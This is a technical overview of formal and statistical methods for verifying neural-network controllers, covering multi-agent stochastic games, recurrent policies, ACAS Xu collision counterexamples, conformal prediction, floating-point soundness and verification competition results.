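In a *neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic game*, agents perceive their surroundings through neural networks and choose actions simultaneously. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) studies such games between two agents with opposite goals. Each agent's network sorts the continuous state into one of finitely many *percepts*, such as "the car is in the top left square". The agents then pick actions from short lists. Their internal states may change at random, while the continuous state follows fixed equations.

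Only the perception is neural. The analysis computes the agents' strategies itself, so it does not give a verdict on a trained policy.

The percepts divide the continuous states into regions. For a classifier with rectified linear units, these regions are polyhedra. The algorithm then splits them further until all the states in a region lead to the same regions under each pair of actions. In the paper's example, two cars look for parking spaces on a square field 4 units wide, which the percepts divide into 16 squares. A car moves half a unit per step. If it moves left from the left half of a square, it enters the next square, but from the right half it stays in the same one. The algorithm therefore cuts each square into four smaller squares, which gives an 8 × 8 grid for each car and 4,096 combinations of positions.

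For each region, the algorithm computes a value, the total reward that the first agent can guarantee on average. It starts with zero everywhere and repeatedly applies

$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = \max_{p}\, \min_{q} \sum_{a,b} p(a)\,q(b)\Big(r(s,a,b) + \beta \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a,b)\,V(s')\Big)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities with which the two agents choose their actions $a$ and $b$, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is a discount that makes later rewards count less. A linear program solves this small game for each region and also gives the strategies. The parking example took 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds. For this run, Yan and colleagues replaced the neural network with a simpler classifier whose boundaries form the regular grid. A network's slanted boundaries could produce many more regions.

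The computed value discounts future crashes, so it is not a probability of safety. With the paper's discount of 0.6, a crash ten steps away counts for 0.6 percent of its full penalty. In one part of the field where a crash is unavoidable, the computed strategy delays it because a later crash carries a smaller penalty. The penalty also depends on the percepts, so two cars that nearly touch across the border between two squares do not count as having crashed. To guarantee safety, a designer would have to base the penalty on actual distances and drop the discount, but the convergence proof relies on the discount.

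### When the other agent is not an enemy

In the parking game, the second car tries to hit the first one or keep it from parking, but most drivers have other goals. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives each agent its own reward and looks for *equilibria*. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. In a correlated equilibrium, the agents receive recommendations from a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and no agent gains by disobeying.

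The paper applies this to two aircraft that both use VerticalCAS. Each pilot's response to an advisory depends partly on how much they trust the system. With equilibrium strategies, the aircraft reached a safe difference in altitude sooner than in an analysis that treated the pilots as opponents. Both analyses use the same advisory networks, so the difference in timing comes from the assumption about the other pilot.

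However, an equilibrium protects an agent only if the others follow it too. At the narrow junction from the previous section, "vehicle 1 goes first" and "vehicle 2 goes first" can both be equilibria. If each vehicle follows the one that favours it, they crash. A proof based on an equilibrium therefore requires a reason, such as a traffic rule, to expect that all agents will follow the same one.

Equilibria also take a lot of computation to find, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. The largest parking example in this paper had 386 states and covered eight steps. Yan and colleagues consider only a limited number of steps. They cite a result that no algorithm can decide in every case whether agents in such games can reach a goal when time is unlimited.

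### What an agent remembers

Both papers let each strategy depend on the full state of the game, although a real agent would have only its percepts. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) removes this assumption for one agent, while its opponent still sees everything. The paper describes the computation as demanding because it must manipulate many polyhedra. In a similar setting, *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2024) does part of the computation in advance, so that each agent solves only one linear program per step during play.

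An agent that sees only part of the state often needs memory. When a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, the camera shows an empty road, just as it would if nobody were there. A policy that uses only the current image has to act the same way in both cases. A *recurrent* network can tell them apart because it stores numbers, called its *hidden state*, and updates them at every step:

$$(a_t,\, h_{t+1}) = r(o_t, h_t)$$

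Here $o_t$ is the observation, $h_t$ the hidden state and $a_t$ the action. The car's safety now depends on which hidden states can occur with which positions. Suppose one hidden number is 1 if the pedestrian disappeared on the left of the van, another is 1 if they disappeared on the right, and the car brakes if either is 1. While the pedestrian is behind the van, one of the numbers is always 1. A box that lets both numbers range from 0 to 1 includes the case in which both are 0 and the car does not brake, so the analysis would report a danger that cannot occur.

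Errors of this kind can grow with time. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* gives an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and a single stored number $z$:

$$z_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1) - \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) + z\big)$$

The first inner term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2. The second term is never smaller than the first, so if $z$ starts at 0 it stays there. A mixed-integer program finds this, but an analysis that bounds the two terms separately allows $z$ to rise by 1 at every step.

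### Requirements beyond avoiding a bad state

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes requirements on a whole run by combining statements about single states with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, "always eventually at the charger" means a robot returns to its charger again and again, while "eventually always at the charger" means it gets there and stays.

These requirements need different kinds of evidence. An analysis can prove that something eventually happens by showing that it happens within some number of steps on every run. It can refute this by finding a *lasso*, a run that returns to an earlier state without having met the requirement and can repeat the same loop forever. The hidden state must be the same on both visits, or the policy might act differently the second time. Proving that something always holds requires an invariant over both physical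 and hidden states.

The 2025 paper combines these techniques for one or more agents, with or without memory, that act in fixed steps. The networks and equations of motion must be piecewise linear or approximated by piecewise linear functions. The method therefore cannot treat transformers exactly, because they process a history of observations through a mechanism called attention. Marzari and colleagues list transformers as an open challenge. Under the paper's assumptions, an algorithm can decide every requirement over a limited number of steps, but none can do so over unlimited time.

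One of its methods for finding an invariant ignores the start states. Suppose a system halves $x$ at every step and $|x|$ can never exceed 8. After three steps, $|x|$ is at most 1 wherever it started. If that range is safe, only the first three steps still need to be checked from the actual start states.

The lasso algorithm as printed contains a mistake. It checks whether the same state can occur at two different times, but the two visits may belong to different runs. If $x$ starts between 0 and 1 and grows by 1 at every step, $x = 1$ can occur at the start of one run and after one step of another. The algorithm would report a loop, although no run repeats a state. A correct implementation must require both visits to be on the same run.

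The experiments had a time limit of 10,000 seconds:

- **Cart-pole, unlimited time.** The requirement was to keep the pole's angle below a limit and the cart near the centre. A policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units passed for all four angle limits, in 5 to 12 seconds each. For a single layer of 32 units, the time ranged from 41 seconds to more than the limit. The cart always started at the centre with the pole upright, so the proofs cover very few start states.
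- **Pendulum, eventually upright.** For a policy with two recurrent layers of 10 units, three of the four checks ran out of time.
- **Lunar lander, up to ten steps.** The method took 396 to 553 seconds to check the lander's tilt after ten steps, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for the best earlier method. This is about four times as fast, not ten times, as the paper suggests for longer runs.
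- **Two and four agents, up to nine steps in each part of the requirement.** The agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks. The time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

The paper replaces the nonlinear equations of these systems with piecewise-linear approximations. Unless the approximations enclose the original equations, the proofs apply only to the approximations.

The requirements for several agents cover only whether the first agent reaches landmarks, not whether agents collide. The paper reports that the agent meets "eventually always at a landmark" but not "always eventually at a landmark". These results contradict each other, because any agent that meets the first requirement also meets the second, so the labels are probably swapped.

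A related logic can express what a group of agents can guarantee, whatever the others do. Akintunde, Botoeva, Kouvaros and Lomuscio used mixed-integer programs to check such statements for the two-aircraft problem over a limited number of steps. Yan and colleagues later built on their model.

### Sampling the memories that can occur

Finding every hidden state that can occur is often too hard. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, published in May, estimate how many of these states lead to an undesired action:

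1. During training, their method records which hidden states occur in which situations.
2. It uses these records to train a classifier that predicts whether a given hidden state can occur in a given situation.
3. For each situation of interest, it draws random hidden states and keeps those the classifier accepts.
4. It runs the policy on these states and counts how often the undesired action follows.

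In the navigation tasks, an undesired action is one that leads to a collision. In the box-pushing tasks, it is failing to push when an agent stands in front of the box. The table shows the average violation rates from a million random hidden states, with error margins in percentage points.

| Task | Agents | With the classifier | Without it | Slower method based on bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 1 | 1.42% ± 1.0 | 23.87% | 1.44% in 223 s |
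| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 1 | 13.37% ± 1.05 | 21.24% | 13.01% in 1,051 s |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 1 | 0.79% ± 2.61 | 4.94% | no result in 45 min |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 2 | 1.18% ± 1.76 | not reported | not applicable |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 2 | 1.73% ± 2.12 | not reported | not applicable |

Once the classifier was trained, each estimate took less than a twentieth of a second. Without the classifier, the rates were much higher because most of the sampled hidden states could never occur.

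Marzari and Marchesini state that their margins hold with 99 percent confidence, but they assume that a classifier with a 1 percent error rate can shift the result by only about 1 percentage point. The shift can be much larger. Suppose that 10 out of 100 sampled hidden states can occur and that one of these 10 leads to a collision. If the classifier wrongly rejects only that one, its error rate is 1 percent, but the method reports a violation rate of zero instead of 10 percent. The agreement with the slower method on the small grids is encouraging, though on the 8 × 8 grid both methods used the same kind of learned classifier.

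This method would not prove safety even if the margin were correct. The rate weights all accepted hidden states equally, however often they occur in practice, and it covers single decisions rather than whole runs. For a team, the method reports the worst agent's rate. If each of two agents fails 1.7 percent of the time, the chance that at least one fails may be as high as 3.4 percent.

### Teams of any size

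The methods above require the number of agents to be known in advance, but a warehouse may add robots after the proof is finished. For example, *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) defines neuro-symbolic games for $n$ players, but each analysis is for a particular $n$.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio, among others, have worked on proofs that cover every team size at once. One approach is to find a *cutoff*, a number $c$ such that if all teams of up to $c$ agents are safe, larger teams are safe too. Suppose identical robots respond to a shared signal but not to each other. If two of them collide in a team of 100, they would also collide without the other 98, so checking teams of two is enough.

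The cutoff needs its own proof. Checking teams of two would miss the danger on the bridge that can carry two trucks but not three. The argument about removing robots also fails if the robots respond to each other, because two robots may move differently without the third.

Another approach uses limits on what each agent observes. Suppose each robot observes only its three nearest neighbours and the robots do not affect each other physically. The next positions of any two robots then depend on at most eight robots: the pair and three neighbours of each. If a proof shows that no pair can collide at the next step from any collision-free arrangement of these eight, it also covers larger teams. Smaller teams need their own checks because some neighbours are missing. With four state variables per robot, the proof for eight robots involves 32 variables, and if the robots have recurrent policies,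 it must also include their hidden states.

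## Judging whether a proof holds up

A claim that a controller is "verified" may cover every possible run of a real machine or only a single decision in a simplified model. Seven questions can help a reader judge such a claim, and the first is about the model.

1. Which model does the proof cover? It may use the plant's differential equations, an approximation such as Euler steps, or a simplified copy of the controller.
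2. What does the controller output, and when? In the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition, three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its requirement if it holds each action for 0.05 seconds. Immrax, which treats the controller as acting at every instant, found a violation, as Sasaki and colleagues report.
3. Who else acts? In one VerticalCAS encounter from the same competition, the aircraft stays safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. It does not if the pilot always chooses the one that leads closest to the other aircraft.
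4. Which start states does the proof include? CORA's proof for cart-pole covers a box whose sides are 40 percent of the required length. With four variables, that is 2.6 percent of the required volume.
5. How long does the proof cover, and does it include the time between decisions?
6. Does the guarantee hold for every run, or does it limit the probability of failure? A failure rate measured in tests is weaker than either.
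7. Which software produced the result, and does the machine use the same arithmetic?

### Correct decisions that end in a collision

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process and calculated a score for each advisory in each situation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that the system issues the advisory with the best score. The table of scores was very large, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. The networks therefore learned by imitating a computed table, not by trial and error. They still form a policy in a closed loop, so the same questions apply to a proof about them.

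The networks can advise the aircraft to do nothing or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Researchers have long used them to test tools that analyse networks alone. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists 186 such checks, based on ten properties. One property requires the network to advise a turn whenever the intruder, the other aircraft, is straight ahead and approaching. Tools have proved many of these properties, but a proof that the network advises a turn does not show that the turn comes early enough or that later advisories will not undo it.

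Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Their assumptions favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The aircraft start more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart. A near mid-air collision occurs if they are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

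To simplify the analysis, Bak and Tran rounded the state to the centre of a cell before passing it to the networks. The analysis then only has to run a network once for each cell, instead of bounding its output over a set. It works backward from collisions:

1. It divides all possible collisions into 1,267,200 sets according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the previous advisory, and whether their altitudes are converging.
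2. For each set, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. It keeps only the states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. It repeats the last two operations until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are far enough apart to be a valid start state.

The search found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then ran the original networks from the same start state, without rounding, and the aircraft collided again. They describe four such cases in detail:

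| Own speed | Intruder's speed | Final distance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 309 ft | The aircraft turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but was too slow to escape |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 254 ft | The advisories turned the aircraft into the intruder's path |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 498.5 ft | The aircraft kept turning right until the end |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | under 500 ft | A gentle left turn changed to a sharp right turn shortly before the collision |

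In the second case, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if neither had turned. Engineers often evaluate such systems by running many simulations with and without them and comparing the number of near collisions. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions like this one.

The fourth case probably occurs because the networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle, which jumps from −180 to 180 degrees when the intruder passes directly behind. The advisory changed at exactly that moment, although the positions had hardly changed.

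Random testing found only some of these problems. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude. A batch produced 17 collisions on average, typically between a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. Across all the batches, the fastest aircraft to collide with an intruder was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

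The safety proof took 32 minutes and covers aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is close to the speed of sound. It applies only if the aircraft's software rounds the state in the same way as the proof. It also checks for collisions only once per second, and two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in 0.42 seconds, between checks.

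### Testing a counterexample

Bak and Tran's replay on the original networks is also the way to tell a real counterexample from a spurious one. The replay must use the original policy with its real timing, a single start state and, if the model includes disturbances, a specific value for each. If the simulated run reaches an unsafe state, the counterexample is real, at least in the model. If the result is close, a sound calculation like CORA's should confirm it.

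If the simulated run stays safe, that start state is not a counterexample, but another state in the same set might be. The analysis should then divide the set more finely and try again. Bak and Tran simulate from a state in the middle of each set, which avoids numerical problems at the edges, and halve the cell sizes whenever the simulated run is safe. They prove that this process eventually either finds a real collision or proves the rounded system safe, though the second outcome would not prove the original system safe.

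Repeating the simulation from slightly different start states also helps. The third collision in the table is only 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit, so a small change in the model could turn it into a near miss, whereas the second is almost 250 feet inside.

### A proof about a copy of the controller

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (June 2026), Farooq and Iqbal verify a simplified copy of each policy. In their main experiment, five simulated drones move on a 20 × 20 grid, exchange messages and try to capture three targets. For each drone, they train a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action, to imitate the drone's neural network. On new examples, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9 percent of the time.

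The model checker PRISM then calculated how likely the drones are to meet 18 requirements if the trees control them. They met 16, including all five for safety. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3 percent, and the limit was 1 percent. Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks 10,000 times:

| Event | Calculated for the trees | Measured for the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
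| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| All drones keep the minimum separation | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures every target | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The results for the trees and the networks differ by at most 0.6 percentage points on the three safety requirements in the table. This is good evidence that the two behave similarly under the test conditions, but it does not prove how the networks behave in every situation. If the networks always crash from one start arrangement in a million, 10,000 random runs have a 99 percent chance of missing all such arrangements.

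The 97.9 percent agreement does not close this gap. A run can last 200 steps, so a drone's tree and network may disagree about four times per run, and a single disagreement could cause a crash. Farooq and Iqbal derive a bound that adds the expected number of disagreements to the calculated risk:

$$0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 \approx 4.2$$

A probability cannot exceed 1, so this bound is useless, as the paper acknowledges. For the same formula to guarantee a risk below 1 percent, the tree and the network would have to disagree on no more than about one decision in 29,000.

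The calculation for the trees also relies on estimates. It covers two drones at a time and uses 1,000 recorded runs to predict what the others will do. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal conclude that the risk would still be well below 1 percent even with the worst-case error from these predictions, but they put that error at 1.68 percentage points, which is above 1 percent by itself.

The simulations support a claim about the networks that doesn't depend on the trees. If the runs were independent, 20 collisions in 10,000 runs mean that the collision rate is below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. The designers could make the proof more relevant by flying the drones with the trees instead of the networks. Disagreements between the two would then no longer matter, but the estimates of the other drones' behaviour still would.

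### A guarantee for every run or for most runs

*Conformal prediction* makes a statistical guarantee precise without requiring a model of the system. It gives each test run a score, such as the greatest distance a car strays from the centre of its lane. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain how to calculate a limit that the next run will exceed with probability at most $\delta$. With $K$ test runs, the limit is the $p$-th smallest score, where

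$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 test runs and $\delta = 0.01$, $p$ is 990. If the 990th smallest score is 0.4 metres, the car will stay within 0.4 metres of the centre on its next run with a probability of at least 99 percent. This works because the new run is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 99 percent chance of being among the lowest 990.

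The guarantee holds only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the test runs, so tests done in summer do not cover driving on ice. The 99 percent is an average over start states, like the failure rates from ordinary testing, and also over which test runs happened to occur. Guaranteeing a very small risk requires many tests. For a probability of 99.9999 percent, conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 runs.

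Sound methods can be much slower than statistical ones even for a single decision. Marzari and colleagues compare ways of finding all the inputs for which a VerticalCAS network makes an unsafe choice. An exact method took 6,352 seconds. A sound approximation found 90.8 percent of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds, and a statistical method found 90.5 percent in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06 percent.

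A sound proof is worth the effort if a single failure would be unacceptable or if an attacker could choose the worst conditions. It requires trustworthy equations and a system small enough to analyse. For a controller with a camera, a very large network or poorly understood physics, a statistical guarantee may be the only realistic option. Such a guarantee makes sense if the test conditions match real use and the owner can accept a known rate of failure.

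Conformal prediction and a sound proof can also be combined. Suppose conformal prediction shows, with at least 99 percent probability, that a camera's position error will stay below 0.5 metres throughout the next run. If a sound proof shows that the controller is safe for every error up to 0.5 metres, the next run is safe with at least the same probability. The camera's error must be measured with the same controller running, because the controller's actions affect what the camera sees.

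### Rounding in the solver and on the machine

Computers round numbers, and this can invalidate a proof that is correct on paper. In single precision, for example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 instead of 1. A careful verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited careless rounding to find inputs for which a network broke a property that a verifier had supposedly proved.

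Solvers for mixed-integer programs also allow slight violations of constraints. The big-M encoding of a rectified linear unit contains the constraint $z - s \le Mq$, where $q = 0$ should force the output $z$ to equal the input $s$. If the solver accepts 0.00001 as zero and $M$ is 100,000, the output may exceed the input by 1. This error adds behaviour that the network does not have, so it can only make a proof fail. But a rounding error that makes the solver discard a case containing a real crash produces a false proof. To limit such errors, $M$ should be no larger than the calculated bounds require.

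The machine that runs the controller rounds numbers too. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that bounds that are correct for a network in exact arithmetic may not hold when the same network runs on a real computer. The network's output can depend on the order in which the processor adds numbers, and this order may change between runs. A proof can account for this by bounding the rounding error and treating it as a disturbance to the action. If the policy chooses the highest-scoring action from a list, the proof must allow for either action when the top two scores are nearly equal.

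Rounding has also made it hard to judge verifiers against each other. Suppose an output of 1 or more is unsafe and the network's highest possible output is 0.99995. One tool correctly proves the network safe, while another offers a counterexample, the input that produces 0.99995. If the judges allow a tolerance of 0.0001, both answers count as correct. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new rule under which a counterexample that depends on the tolerance still earns points but can no longer overturn another tool's proof.

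Tools in that competition earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. But when tools disagree, the judges accept a proof of safety unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds one.

### How large a system the tools can handle

There are still no standard benchmarks for verifying reinforcement learning policies over many steps, according to Marzari and colleagues. The closest thing is the ARCH-COMP category for neural network control systems, which reached its eighth edition in 2026. Four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, tackled 12 systems on the same hardware, though not every tool attempted every system. Sasaki and colleagues report these results:

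| System | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | three tools proved it, immrax found a violation |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s | depends on the climb rate and the pilot |
| TORA, a moving cart | 4 | 5 or 20 s | three tools proved all three controllers, immrax two |
| Unicycle, a simplified car | 4 | 10 s | three tools proved it in 7 to 11 s |
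| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | two tools proved one controller, three found a violation in the other |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 6 s | four tools proved one controller, two proved the other |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | CORA proved it for a smaller start set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | no tool proved it for the full start set |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | four tools proved it in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
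| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | three tools proved it in 3 to 7 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | three tools found a violation |
| Quadcopter | 12 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min |

For attitude control, the competition's results table lists a violation found by immrax, but according to the text, immrax proved the system safe. A reader who wants to rely on the result would have to run the tool again.

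The tools can therefore handle up to 12 state variables, but only for short periods and limited start sets. The quadcopter's angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero, and JuliaReach could prove it safe only when the start ranges of the other six variables were each cut to a hundredth of their original width. The networks are also small, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. The overall results hardly changed from 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some systems.

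The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. Docking has only four variables and simple equations of motion, but it remains unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its curved safety limit, which allows higher speeds at greater distances. They suggest that cart-pole is hard because its controller acts so often, 50 times per second.

Most of the controllers learned by imitating another controller or by a similar method. Sasaki and colleagues mention reinforcement learning only for docking and navigation. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the navigation controller trained in the usual way, on single states, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states. Both networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, so the difference comes from the training, not network size.
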